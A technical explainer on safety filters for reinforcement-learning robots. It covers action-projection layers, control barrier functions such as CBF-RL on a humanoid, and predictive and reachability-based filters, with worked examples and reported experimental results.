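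USL replaces the next reading with Q_c(s, a), a learned estimate of all the future cost that follows from action a, with later costs counting for less. During training, the policy is penalised whenever this estimate exceeds 0.1. At run time, if the estimate for a proposed action is still above 0.1, USL changes the action in up to 20 small steps to lower the estimate. This is close to the gradient search that Dalal and colleagues had abandoned, and it is still slower than the safety layer, taking 2.5 milliseconds to choose an action compared with 0.8. The search also may not find the closest permitted action, or any permitted action.

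Most of USL's advantage seems to come from training. The four-legged robot violated the constraints in 38.9% of steps with the run-time correction alone, 5.1% with the training penalty alone, and 0.6% with both. The correction works best when the policy's proposed action is already nearly safe. USL can also reduce reward substantially. In the task with hazards, it earned less than half as much as the safety layer.

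### One step is too short for a moving object

The braking car from the first section needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s. A layer that corrected the car's action every 0.1 s and only kept the distance to the wall above zero at the next step would first intervene about 1 m from the wall.

Dalal and colleagues dealt with inertia by tightening the limits. The spaceship's safety layer began correcting actions when the spaceship was 0.05 units from the walls of a corridor 1 unit wide, and the ball's safety layer began when the ball was 0.1 units from the boundary. But a fixed margin has to be large enough for the highest speed, so the car would need a margin of 10 m, even though it can stop in 0.1 m when moving at 1 m/s.

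The linear formula also has a weakness when objects have momentum, because it predicts that the signal will not change if the action is zero. This suits the ball, whose action is its velocity, but a spaceship with its engines off keeps drifting towards the wall. The margin has to cover this error as well.

A better solution is to include the speed in the constraint, as OptLayer does for collisions. Once a part of the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle, its permitted approach speed falls linearly as the gap closes and reaches zero at a minimum distance.

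In *Closed-form Action Projection for Constrained World Model Planning in Robotics*, Bagci, Bi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such a rule. Their simulated arm had to insert pegs and mesh gears while keeping the force at its wrist below 5 newtons. The filter limited both the force that the controller would apply and the speed of approach. With both limits, the arm completed the task without exceeding 5 newtons in 97.6% of peg episodes and 93.1% of gear episodes. Without the speed limit, these figures fell to 59.1% and 35.9%, and retraining the agent without it did not restore them.

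*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) keeps the closed-form correction but changes the signal. It applies the same one-constraint projection to the output of a safety critic, a learned function that scores how safe a state or action is. How well the method looks ahead then depends on the critic's accuracy. Predictive safety filters instead plan several steps ahead at run time.

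### Two limits at once

Suppose the earlier example has a second signal, also at 0.6 with a limit of 1, whose sensitivities are (0, 0.5). The policy proposes (1.6, 1.2), which would raise the signals to 1.4 and 1.2. The multipliers are 1.6 and 0.8. The layer applies only the correction with the larger multiplier and executes (0.8, 1.2), which leaves the second signal above its limit, at 1.2. The closest action that respects both limits is (0.8, 0.8).

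Dalal and colleagues argue that an agent avoiding obstacles usually has only one nearest obstacle, and corners caused no problems in their tasks. They also suggest treating the smaller of two wall distances as a single signal, which worked about as well in the simplest ball task. *Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning via Closed-form Solution* (2025) develops this idea. It merges several constraints with a log-sum-exp function, which smoothly approximates picking the most critical one, so a formula still gives the correction.

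When there are few constraints, a program can try every combination of active constraints. *CALOS* (2026), a safety layer for quadrotors, has five constraints on three torques. At most three independent constraints can be active at once, which leaves 1 + 5 + 10 + 10 = 26 combinations to check. The layer computes the solution for each in parallel and keeps the closest one that satisfies all five constraints.

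The problem is simpler still when each constraint limits only one component of the action. Bagci and colleagues compute a permitted interval for each direction of movement and move any component outside its interval to the nearest end. This gives the exact projection, however many components need correcting. A general solver can be used for other constraints, but *Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (2023) found that optimisation layers considerably increased running time.

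Sometimes no action satisfies all the constraints. The program that Dalal and colleagues solve leaves out the engines' limits, so its solution may be an action the engines can't produce. For instance, if a signal has reached 1.2 and its sensitivities are (0.1, 0), bringing it back to 1 takes a first component of −2, but the spaceship's engines accept only values from −1 to 1. Designers have to decide what happens then. *CALOS* executes the policy's original action, cut back to what the motors can deliver, so the safety constraints no longer influence the action. Bagci and colleagues apply their limits one after another, with the force limit after the speed limit so that the force limit takes priority.

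### When the model is wrong

The corrected action lies exactly on the predicted limit, so even a small error in the model can cause a violation. In the first example, the layer reduced the first component to 0.8 using a sensitivity of 0.5. If the true sensitivity is 0.7, the signal reaches 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.16.

The size of these errors depends on the robot. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of safe learning methods, compared the linear safety layer with USL on several simulated robots. The linear model worked well for a drone with four controls and an arm with three joints. It led to a large increase in violations on a four-legged robot with eight joints, whose movements respond much less linearly to the controls.

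A linear safety layer also did poorly in simulated traffic, in a test by Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. A car had to cross a junction without traffic lights. With a quadratic-programming safety layer, 22.5% of episodes ended in a collision or another violation, compared with 21.1% for a standard learning algorithm with no safety method. Li and colleagues attribute the result to the linear approximation of the constraints. The difference means little, since the standard deviations were 14.5 and 10.7 percentage points over three runs, but there is no sign that the layer helped. USL had violations in 11.5% of episodes, and the team's own method in 4.5%. That method combines a cautious policy with a filter that uses a model of the car's motion and a learned correction for the model's errors.

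Bagci and colleagues calculate the constraint instead of learning it. The robot's controller is a program, so their filter uses the controller's equations and current settings to calculate how much force an action will produce. This works only if the settings are right. When the filter used standard values instead of the current ones, the share of peg episodes completed within the force limit fell from 97.6% to 32.4%.

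An error that makes the filter too cautious can be just as harmful. The simulated robot has a dead zone, a range of small commands that produce no force. A filter that ignored the dead zone counted force that never reached the peg and restricted the arm so much that the success rate dropped to 11.1%. These tests all took place in simulation, where the filter can read every setting directly. On a real robot, engineers would have to get these values from the controller or estimate them.

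## Keeping a humanoid robot inside a safe region

OptLayer slowed a robot arm as it neared an obstacle, so that its permitted approach speed reached zero before contact. A control barrier function generalises this rule and comes with a proof that the system stays safe. It is a function of the state, usually written h, that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The filter limits how fast h can fall, and the limit tightens as h approaches zero.

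In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) used control barrier functions to train Unitree's G1 humanoid robot to walk around obstacles and climb stairs. A filter corrected unsafe actions during training in simulation. The team removed the filter before running the policy on the real robot, so their results are evidence of how much of a filter's effect a policy can learn to reproduce.

### A speed limit that tightens with distance

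The barrier may fall no faster than α times its present value:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

where α is a positive number that the designer chooses. Suppose that a robot's action is its velocity, that h is the gap in metres between the robot and an obstacle, and that α is 2 per second. At a gap of 0.5 m, h may fall by at most 2 × 0.5 = 1 metre per second, so the robot may approach at no more than 1 m/s. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s straight at the obstacle, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s. At 0.25 m the cap is 0.5 m/s, and at contact it is zero.

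The robot stays safe because h can shrink at a rate of at most α times its value, so it never falls below h(0)·e^(−αt), which is always positive. With α = 2 per second, a robot that starts 0.5 m from the unsafe region and always moves at the cap is still 6.8 cm away after one second and 0.9 cm away after two. If something pushes the robot into the unsafe region, h becomes negative and the same condition requires it to rise, which moves the robot back toward the safe region.

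With a larger α, the filter intervenes later and more abruptly. At α = 4, the cap at 0.5 m is 2 m/s, so the proposal of 1.5 m/s passes unchanged. The filter first slows a robot moving at 1.5 m/s when the gap is 1.5/α, which is 0.75 m for α = 2 and 0.375 m for α = 4. From then on, the robot has to decelerate at α times its speed, starting at 3 m/s² for α = 2 and 6 m/s² for α = 4. The higher rate may be more than its legs can manage.

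In two or three dimensions, the filter solves

minimise ‖v − p‖² subject to ∇h·v ≥ −α·h

where p is the proposed velocity, v the executed one, and ∇h the list of rates at which h changes with each coordinate. This is a single linear inequality, so the closed-form correction from the previous section solves it. The correction removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle. If the policy proposes 1.5 m/s forwards and 0.5 m/s sideways, the robot moves at 1 m/s forwards and still 0.5 m/s sideways.

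The gap alone works as a barrier here only because the robot's action is its velocity. The braking car from the first section chooses its acceleration, which has no immediate effect on how fast the gap closes, so a limit on that rate does not limit the action. The car's barrier has to include speed. The control-invariant set v² ≤ 10d gives the barrier h = 10d − v², for which dh/dt = −2v(5 + a), where a is the acceleration. At 10.5 m and 10 m/s, h is 5. With α = 2, the condition then requires braking at 4.5 m/s² or more. With α = 10, it requires only 2.5 m/s², the same as the projection in the first section, which let the car use up its whole margin in one step of 0.1 s. A smaller α makes the car start braking earlier than it did under the plain projection.

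### The cost of a finite time step

The proof assumes that the filter updates the action continuously, but a real controller holds each action for a period Δt. A robot approaching at the speed cap therefore loses a fraction αΔt of its gap to the obstacle at each step. With α = 2 and steps of 0.1 s, the gap shrinks from 0.5 m to 0.4 m and then to 0.32 m. With steps of 0.6 s, the same robot starts 0.5 m away at the allowed 1 m/s, travels up to 0.6 m before the next update, and hits the obstacle. So α must not exceed 1/Δt.

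A smaller error arises when the boundary of the safe region is curved, because the filter treats h as linear over each step. For a robot whose action is its velocity, Yang and colleagues prove that after k steps

h_k ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k · h₀ − μ/(αΔt)

where μ is the largest error that the linear approximation makes in one step. Imagine a robot moving at 1 m/s along the inside edge of a round arena with a radius of 5 m. Moving parallel to the edge looks harmless to first order, but after 0.1 s the robot is 1 mm outside. With α = 2, the last term limits the accumulated error to about 0.001/0.2 m, or 5 mm. With steps of 0.01 s, the limit is 0.5 mm. The G1's simulator used steps of 0.005 s, for which this error is probably negligible compared with the robot's other sources of error.

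### Learning behind a barrier with a poor model

Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions*, had already combined a barrier filter with a learning agent. They wanted the agent to be safe from its first action, even if engineers had only a rough model of the system. Their model of the next state is

next state = f(s) + g(s)·a + d(s)

where f and g come from the rough model and d is its unknown error. They estimated d with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives each prediction a margin of uncertainty. The filter assumes the worst error within that margin, so safety holds with high probability rather than certainty. As data accumulate, the margin shrinks and the filter interferes less.

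Sometimes no available action satisfies the condition, for instance because a motor is too weak. Cheng and colleagues therefore let the filter violate the condition by an amount ε, but add a huge multiple of ε, such as 10¹²ε, to the quantity that the filter minimises. The filter then violates the condition only when every available action would, and by as little as possible.

In one experiment, an agent had to balance a simulated pendulum without letting it tilt more than 1 radian from upright. The rough model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%. The pendulum never left the safe region during training with the filter, whereas two standard algorithms violated the limit severely. In another experiment, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and tried to save fuel. The filter enforced a gap of 2 m without any violations. Without the filter, almost all trials had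 collisions, even late in training. One of the two algorithms never learned to drive well, with or without the filter, but the filter still kept its car safe.

Cheng and colleagues also wanted the policy to learn from the filter's corrections, so they trained a second neural network to reproduce past corrections and included its output in the next proposal that the filter checked. Under the first policy, the filter held the pendulum at the edge of the safe region. By the end of training, the pendulum moved quickly to the upright position and the filter made no corrections.

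In *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions*, Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan later improved the estimate of the model's error by replacing the Gaussian process with a disturbance observer, which updates the estimate as the system runs. In simulations of a wheeled robot and a quadrotor, their method violated the safety constraints less often than a leading method based on Gaussian processes and needed less data and computation.

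### Can the policy manage without the filter?

A policy can come to depend on its filter. If the filter stops the robot whenever it walks towards a wall, walking towards walls has few consequences, so training does little to discourage the policy from proposing it. Other filters might seem unnecessary because they make no corrections in the final policy's normal operation.

Yang and colleagues therefore combined the filter with a barrier reward, which penalises a proposal that needs correcting:

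r = min(∇h·p + αh, 0) + exp(−‖p − v‖²/σ²) − 1

The first term is zero when the proposal satisfies the condition and otherwise equals minus the shortfall. The rest is zero when the filter changes nothing and approaches −1 for large corrections. For the proposal of 1.5 m/s in the example above, the shortfall and the correction are both 0.5. With σ = 0.5, the reward is −0.5 + e^(−1) − 1, or about −1.13. The team multiplied this by 100 in its navigation task, so the robot would lose 113 points for the proposal. It earned 20 points for a step straight towards the goal and lost only 1 for a collision, so almost all of the incentive to be safe came from the barrier.

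In that task, an agent had to cross a square world with randomly placed obstacles to reach a goal. The team trained policies with and without each component, using 4,096 simulated copies of the world at once, and then tested each policy in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the percentage of those environments in which the agent succeeded.

| Training method | Tested with filter | Tested without filter |
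|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | not tested | 51.4 |
| Barrier reward only | not tested | 91.9 |
| Filter only | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Filter and barrier reward | 99.0 | 92.7 |

The agent trained only with the filter did very well when the filter was on, but when it was off, the agent did worse than one with no safety training. Adding the barrier reward removed most of this dependence on the filter.

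Without a filter at test time, though, the agent trained with both components beat the one trained with the reward alone by only 0.8 percentage points, which could easily be chance in 1,000 environments. The filter's benefit was clearer during training, when it prevented violations and the agents using it learned faster.

The team repeated the experiment with random noise added to the agent's motion, with a standard deviation of 20% of the agent's maximum speed. The agent trained with both components still succeeded 99.0% of the time with the filter and 91.7% without it. The agent trained with the reward alone fell to 87.6%. Training behind the filter therefore seems to make the policy slightly more robust to noise, by about 4 percentage points.

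### Obstacles and stairs

The G1's policy sets target positions for its 12 lower-body joints 50 times a second. A barrier for a walking robot's full dynamics would be very hard to write, so Yang and colleagues wrote barriers for simpler quantities. For obstacles, h was the gap between the robot and the nearest obstacle, both treated as round, and the action was the robot's horizontal velocity. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the front of the next step. A matrix called the Jacobian converts joint speeds into the foot's speed, so the same kind of condition limits how fast the foot may approach the step.

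The team transferred the policies from simulation to the real robot without further training. In the obstacle trial, the robot located obstacles with an onboard camera. An operator commanded a velocity that would have led to a collision, but the robot changed its velocity and walked around the obstacles. It then climbed stairs made of wooden pallets, with risers 14 cm high. Without seeing the stairs, it used measurements of its own joints and motion to decide when to climb and how high to lift its feet. It also climbed several kinds of concrete stairs outdoors.

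On indoor stairs with 30 cm risers, the policy trained with the barrier components climbed up and down, while a policy trained without them caught its feet and stumbled. The stair policy's training also rewarded lifting the feet according to the height of the next step and penalised force on the swinging foot, which may account for part of the improvement. The trials are demonstrations without reported success rates, so they show that a policy trained this way can work on a real robot but not how often it fails.

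### The case for removing the filter, and its price

Yang and colleagues give several reasons for running the robot without a filter. The main one is that a filter calculates its correction from an estimate of the robot's position and surroundings, which is noisy on a real humanoid. A policy trained on noisy observations can learn actions that are safe despite the noise. They also cite the robot's limited computing power and tight time limits, and the overcautious behaviour that can result when a policy hasn't been trained to account for the filter that corrects it.

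Computing power is the weakest of these reasons in their own set-up, because a single barrier needs only a short formula. The argument about sensing is stronger, but the navigation experiment does not test it, since the noise affected the agent's motion and not its observations. The success rate with the filter did not fall under that noise. Without the filter, failures rose from 1.0% to 7.3%, which is a reason to keep it wherever the robot knows its position well.

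Removing the filter also removes the guarantee at run time. The bound on h holds only if every executed action satisfies the barrier condition, and a neural network trained to satisfy it may still violate it in an unfamiliar situation. Engineers then have only the policy's test results to rely on. Even with the filter on, the guarantee would not have fully carried over to the G1, because it was proved for the simplified model of a robot that can change its velocity at will.

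Other teams have run a filter on humanoid robots. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes two systems for the G1. One, p-SSA, corrects a human operator's commands using obstacle positions from an Apple Vision Pro headset. The other, ConstrainedMimic, enforces constraints on already trained policies, but its designers assume that the layout of the surroundings is known. The electrical-switching project itself uses a depth camera on the robot. Its filter treats nearby objects as obstacles, except for the one the operator has selected, because the robot has to touch the switch to operate it. These systems suggest that humanoids can run a filter in real time, and that much of the remaining difficulty is in supplying it with the positions of objects.

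### Where the barrier comes from

A barrier is valid only if, in every safe state, the system has at least one available action that satisfies the condition. Suppose an engineer gave the braking car the rule "speed at most twice the distance", copied from the robot with α = 2. The rule would allow 10 m/s at 5 m from the wall. To keep following it, the car would then have to brake at 2 × 10 = 20 m/s², four times what its brakes can deliver, so the rule is not a valid barrier.

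Cheng and colleagues assumed they were given a valid safe set, and they describe computing one as difficult and computationally demanding. Yang and colleagues wrote their barriers by hand and leave automatic discovery of barriers to future work. *CrossSafe* (2026) reviews earlier work in which researchers trained neural networks to act as barriers for systems with many state variables. A learned barrier can be wrong, so some teams measure its errors on separate test data and bound them with conformal prediction, a statistical method that again gives a probabilistic guarantee.

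Even a valid barrier depends on accurate measurements. If the camera overestimates every distance by 10 cm, the filter still permits some forward speed when the robot touches the obstacle. Engineers can correct for this by subtracting 10 cm from h. Random errors also make the speed cap fluctuate, and the fluctuations grow with α. An error of 5 cm changes the cap by 0.1 m/s when α is 2 and by 0.5 m/s when α is 10.

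### Several barriers at once

Each additional barrier adds an inequality to the filter's program. If the obstacles stand still, a robot that can stop instantly can always satisfy all the inequalities, because stopping keeps every gap from shrinking. Moving obstacles can make the inequalities conflict. Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s from 0.4 m away, and a wall is 0.05 m behind the robot. With α = 2, the gap to the person may close at no more than 0.8 m/s, so the robot has to retreat at 0.2 m/s or more. But the wall's barrier limits its retreat to 0.1 m/s, so no velocity satisfies both inequalities.

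Designers can allow a condition to be violated but penalise the violation heavily, as Cheng and colleagues did, or they can merge the barriers into one. Merging can make the safe region smaller than necessary and does not in general guarantee a solution. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives conditions under which the program with several barriers has a solution. Engineers can check these conditions before relying on the filter.

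Handling several barriers also takes longer to compute. Yang and colleagues used only the nearest obstacle or wall, partly because running a general solver at every step in thousands of simulations would have been too slow. In *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025) avoid most of that work by using a formula that gives the exact correction for any number of active constraints, once the filter has identified them. In the previous section's example with two signals over their limits, the formula corrects both at once, whereas the simpler layer corrected only one.

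Finding the active constraints is the slow part. *CALOS* tries every combination at every step, which is practical with five constraints but not with dozens. Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues save time because a robot's situation usually changes little from one step to the next. Their program starts with the constraints that were active at the previous step, calculates the correction, and checks that every multiplier is non-negative and that all the other constraints hold. If these checks pass, the correction is exact; otherwise, the program searches for the new set of active constraints.

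In a simulated aircraft with limits on its roll and yaw rates, the program had to search at only 8 of 3,000 steps. In a simulation of three quadrotors flying among 16 obstacles, which required 54 barrier conditions and 18 limits on the controls, it searched at 112 of 2,000 steps and was on average 6.74 times as fast as a general solver. It also made CBF-RL training considerably faster, with a larger speedup when there were more obstacles, so future policies can train with several barriers at once.

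The speed does not make the filter safer. The formula assumes that a solution exists and that no active constraint is redundant. To ensure that a solution existed, the aircraft's program had to allow a condition to be violated, with a penalty. The system can also briefly violate a constraint between updates unless the designer tightens the conditions to compensate.

### Stopping short of the goal

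A filter can keep a robot safe but stop it from doing its job. If a robot always heads straight for its goal and a round pillar is exactly in the way, its proposed velocity at the pillar's edge points straight into the pillar. The filter removes all of that velocity, and the robot stands still. Control theorists call such a point an undesired equilibrium.

In *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025) assume that the original controller would reach the goal from anywhere without a filter. They prove that the filtered system can then come to rest away from its goal only on the boundary of the safe region, at points where the filter's correction exactly cancels the original motion. Changing α does not move or remove these points, and a larger α only makes the robot arrive at the pillar faster.

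Whether such a point matters in practice depends on its stability. Suppose the pillar has a radius of 0.5 m, counting the robot's own width, the goal is 2 m beyond the pillar's centre, and the proposed speed in metres per second is half the distance to the goal in metres. If the robot reaches the pillar 1 cm off the centre line, it slides sideways slowly at first, then faster, and moves a radian around the pillar within about 2 seconds. This point is a saddle, so the robot stops there only if it arrives exactly in line, which noise makes very unlikely. A stable equilibrium, by contrast, attracts the robot from an area around it, and small disturbances do not free it.

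For systems whose state is a point in a plane, Mestres, Chen and colleagues show that a bounded obstacle always produces at least one undesired equilibrium. The total is always odd, 2l − 1 for some whole number l, of which l are saddles and the rest are stable. The pillar is the best case, with l = 1, because it produces one saddle and no stable undesired equilibria. The team also found stable undesired equilibria in other systems, including one whose safe region was convex and contained no obstacle. For one particular non-convex obstacle, a stable undesired equilibrium exists whichever goal-seeking controller the designer chooses.

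A filtered system can also circle forever or drift away without limit. Mestres, Chen and colleagues show how to tune the filter to rule out both in two-dimensional systems, under mild assumptions. *Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (2026) gives conditions that predict whether a linear system with simple barriers will drift away, get stuck or reach its goal.

Designers can sometimes remove the stable equilibria by changing the controller and filter together. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the controller, α and how the filter measures the size of a correction. For example, the filter might count a change in sideways velocity as smaller than an equal change in forward velocity, so that it turns the robot instead of stopping it. The algorithm simulates the filtered system from many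 starting points and improves these settings to bring the system closer to the goal, while keeping the unfiltered controller stable. In several obstacle-avoidance examples, this removed the stable equilibria while the system stayed in the safe region. When the safe region has a hole, such as one around a pillar, the best possible result still leaves one unstable equilibrium.

This method applies only to linear systems with linear controllers, so it does not cover a neural network controlling a walking robot. A policy trained with the filter active may learn to avoid such points, because it makes no progress while the robot stands at a pillar. The 99.0% success rate in the navigation task suggests that agents can learn this when the obstacles are simple, but a robot could still get stuck in surroundings unlike those in training.

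## Checking that a safe plan still exists: predictive safety filters

A control barrier function describes the safe region in advance, but for many systems nobody knows how to write one. Each time the agent proposes an action, a predictive safety filter instead searches for a plan that starts with that action, or one as close to it as possible, and takes the system to a state already known to be safe. If such a plan exists, the current state is safe, so the filter doesn't need a description of the whole safe region.

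Wabersich and Zeilinger developed such a filter for learning agents in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based control of constrained nonlinear dynamical systems* (2018; final version in *Automatica*, 2021). They adapted it from model predictive control, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again. The controller normally searches for the plan that performs the task best, but the filter leaves the task to the agent and searches only for a safe plan, which Wabersich and Zeilinger consider the easier problem in general.

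### The search for a plan

Let p be the proposed action and s the present state. The filter chooses N actions, a₀ to a_{N−1}, and uses the model f to predict the states that follow. It solves

minimise ‖a₀ − p‖

subject to

- s₀ = s and s_{i+1} = f(s_i, a_i) for i = 0, …, N − 1
- every s_i and a_i obeys the constraints
- s_N lies in the terminal set

The terminal set contains states from which a known controller can obey the constraints forever. For the car in the first section, it could be every state in which the car is parked.

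The filter's objective includes only the first action, a₀. The later actions can be as harsh as the constraints allow, because they serve only to show that a safe continuation exists. The filter executes a₀ and searches again at the next step.

The search considers every sequence of actions that the model allows, while the filter in the first section simulates only braking. The search can therefore also accept an action after which the robot could stay safe only by swerving.

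### A car 12 m from a wall

Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall and moving at 8 m/s. Its brakes can slow it at up to 5 m/s², and each action lasts one second. The agent proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². After one second, the car would be 3 m from the wall and moving at 10 m/s, and it would need 10 m to stop.

If the first acceleration is a, the car is 4 − a/2 metres from the wall after one second, and its speed is 8 + a. Full braking then stops it within (8 + a)²/10 metres, so a safe plan exists if

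(8 + a)² ≤ 10(4 − a/2), which simplifies to a² + 21a + 24 ≤ 0

The largest acceleration that satisfies this is (−21 + √345)/2, or about −1.21. The filter therefore brakes gently at 1.21 m/s² for one second. Its plan after that is to brake fully, which would stop the car 1.36 seconds later, right at the wall.

A filter that replaces rejected actions with full braking returns −5 m/s² instead, which leaves the car 6.5 m from the wall at 3 m/s. If the agent again proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s², the filter now accepts the proposal because it leaves exactly enough distance to stop. A second later, the car has to brake fully again. Its accelerations are then −5, +2 and −5 m/s², a much rougher ride than gentle braking followed by full braking.

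The answer also depends on how long the plan is and where it has to end:

| Length of plan | Condition at the end | First acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | Car has stopped | No solution |
| 2 s | None | −1 |
| 2 s | Car has stopped | −3 |
| 3 s | Car has stopped | −1.21 |
| 1 s | v² ≤ 10d | −1.21 |

With a two-second plan and no condition at the end, the filter brakes at only 1 m/s². The car is then 4.5 m from the wall and needs 4.9 m to stop, so it crashes, even though the plan kept it off the wall for two seconds. Requiring the car to stop by the end of the two-second plan prevents the crash but makes the filter brake harder than necessary. A three-second plan is long enough to find the mildest safe correction. The last row uses the car's largest control-invariant set as the terminal set, which makes a one-second plan long enough. A longer plan can therefore make up for a smaller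 terminal set. This is useful because engineers can often identify a few safe states, such as being parked, but not the largest control-invariant set.

### When the solver finds nothing

Suppose the filter has found a plan of N actions and executes the first. If the model is correct, the system arrives at the predicted state, and the other N − 1 actions still lead from there to the terminal set without breaking a constraint. The filter therefore already has a safe plan it can use if its next search fails.

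The solver can fail because a new plan has to end in the terminal set one step later than the old one did. A car can do this by staying parked for another step. However, Wabersich and Zeilinger also allow terminal sets that the system may leave, provided that it still obeys the constraints afterwards. One of these sets contains the states in which a pendulum hangs within 30° of straight down, turns no faster than 30° per second and has its motor off. A pendulum released at 30° exceeds that speed within about a twentieth of a second. It then swings harmlessly around the bottom, but it has left the terminal set, and there may be no plan that returns it at exactly the required step. The solver can also fail by running out of time.

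When the search with N steps fails, the filter solves the problem again with N − 1. A solution exists, because the rest of the last plan is one, but the solver may find another whose first action is closer to the agent's proposal. If the longer search keeps failing, the filter shortens the plan by one step each time until the system reaches the terminal set, where the known controller takes over. If the solver returns nothing, the filter can carry out the stored actions from the last plan. This works only if the filter starts with a valid plan, so engineers have to switch it on in a state from which it can find one.

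### Planning with a model learned from data

If engineers estimate the model from data, the system will not arrive exactly where the plan predicted, and the stored actions may no longer be safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore leave a margin that grows along the plan. At step i they multiply each limit by 1 − ε_i, where

ε_i = ε(1 − √ρ^i)/(1 − √ρ)

The designer chooses ε, the margin at the first predicted step. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how quickly a controller could steer the system back to the planned path after a deviation. When ρ is near 0, the system recovers almost at once and the margin stays close to ε, but when ρ is near 1, recovery is slow and the margin grows by nearly ε at every step. The margins leave room to repair the old plan after a small prediction error.

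The filter also restricts its plans to states and actions where the model's estimated error is small. This region grows as the agent collects data, so the agent can gradually move into unfamiliar states.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that, with these additions, a whole run is free of violations with at least a chosen probability, provided that the tolerated model error is small enough for the margins. They acknowledge that this limit on the error may be difficult to calculate. In their experiments, they set the margins by simulating systems drawn from their estimate of the real one, so the guarantee depends partly on this sampling. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same problem for neural network models.

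### The pendulum and the quadrotor

In the first experiment, an agent had to swing a simulated pendulum from hanging (0°) to upright (180°) with a weak motor. The angle had to stay between −90° and 190°, so the pendulum could overshoot the top by only 10°. The agent applied full torque in one direction, then the other, then switched the motor off. It had 120 episodes to learn the two switching times. Without the filter, it learned to swing the pendulum up but violated the limits badly along the way.

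The filter planned 50 steps, or one second, ahead and was designed for a 95% probability of a safe run. Its first model was based on just 10 data points near the hanging position, so the filter kept the pendulum to cautious movements. Wabersich and Zeilinger then refined the model with 18,000 data points from that run and repeated the experiment. This time the filter interfered much less, and the agent completed the swing safely.

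The margins in this experiment were very large. With the published settings of ρ = 0.999 and ε = 0.02, the formula halves the limits midway through a plan and reduces them by almost 99% at the end. Every plan therefore had to finish with the pendulum hanging almost motionless.

The second experiment used a simulated quadrotor, whose model had 10 state variables and 3 inputs. The drone started at a height of 3.5 m and had to approach a landing position at 0.2 m as quickly as possible. It was not allowed to go below 0.175 m or climb or descend faster than 1 m/s. The terminal set was any height of at least 1.5 m, where a gentle controller could keep the drone within its limits. So to let the drone hover 2.5 cm above its lowest permitted height, the filter had to find, at every step, a plan for climbing back to 1.5 m.

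The team trained the model on flights at a safe altitude. The drone often touched the ground during 240 learning episodes without the filter, but violated no constraints in 240 episodes with it, although the designers had required only a 90% probability of satisfying them. The learning objective penalised the filter's corrections heavily, and the best policy flew the whole approach without needing any.

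### Planning for every possible disturbance

Wabersich and Zeilinger's filter predicts one path and leaves a margin around it. Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis*, instead compute the reachable set, which contains every state the system could reach under any permitted action and any disturbance within stated bounds. They track which action leads to which part of the set, which gives them the constraints for the projection.

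The car can illustrate the calculation. Write its acceleration as 5α, where α lies between −1 and 1, and suppose that unmodelled effects can shift its position by up to 0.1 m in either direction. After one second, its distance from the wall is

4 − 2.5α + 0.1β

where β can be any number from −1 to 1. The agent chooses α but has no control over β. If the specification requires a distance of at least 3 m at that moment, the inequality must hold even for β = −1, so 3.9 − 2.5α ≥ 3 and α can be at most 0.36. The proposed acceleration of 2 m/s², which is α = 0.4, becomes 1.8 m/s². Without the disturbance, it would just have been acceptable.

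For a nonlinear system, the expression also contains products and powers of the action variables, and its error terms cover disturbances, sensor errors and whatever the polynomial leaves out.

Obstacles make the optimisation harder. A robot can pass a box on the left or on the right, but the average of those two plans goes into the box, so the solver has to choose a side of each obstacle as well as the size of the correction. This is a mixed-integer program, which combines yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities and can take very long to solve in the worst case. Kochdumper and colleagues save time by computing reachable sets in advance, replacing polynomials with linear expressions and merging similar constraints, but all three shortcuts make the filter more cautious.

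### From a model car to simulated traffic

Kochdumper and colleagues tested the filter on a real F1TENTH car, a racing robot about half a metre long. They derived the bounds on disturbances and sensor errors from recordings of the car. The agent had trained without the filter on similar maps. It drove into an obstacle on the test course when the filter was off, but avoided the obstacle and reached its goal when the filter was on. The optimisation took an average of 0.14 seconds on the car's own computer. This is a single demonstration at no more than 0.5 m/s, but it shows that the calculation can run on a small robot.

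The same agent was tested with and without the filter in 2,000 simulated road traffic scenarios. The filter reduced the number of scenarios with a collision from 10 to zero and raised the share in which the agent reached its goal from 95.35% to 96.25%. Each optimisation took 0.043 seconds on average. Merging similar constraints cut this to 0.035 seconds, but the agent reached its goal in one fewer scenario.

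A third test used a simulated quadrotor that moved in a vertical plane and had six state variables. It was rewarded for following a path that ran partly through a forbidden region. A policy trained with a penalty for violations still entered the region, but the filter kept out both an ordinary policy and one trained with the filter. The safe region was convex, so the filter did not have to choose a side on which to pass the forbidden region, and the calculation took only 0.004 seconds.

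The largest system was a quadrotor with 10 state variables, which had to fly through 100 simulated tunnels full of boxes. Kochdumper and colleagues compared their filter with an earlier one that also used reachable sets but picked safe actions by random sampling. Both filters had to correct the agent at 5,078 of 5,760 steps (88%). The average correction was 1.13 m/s with their filter and 1.22 m/s with the earlier one. Optimising the correction therefore helped a little, but the agent had little control over the drone with either filter.

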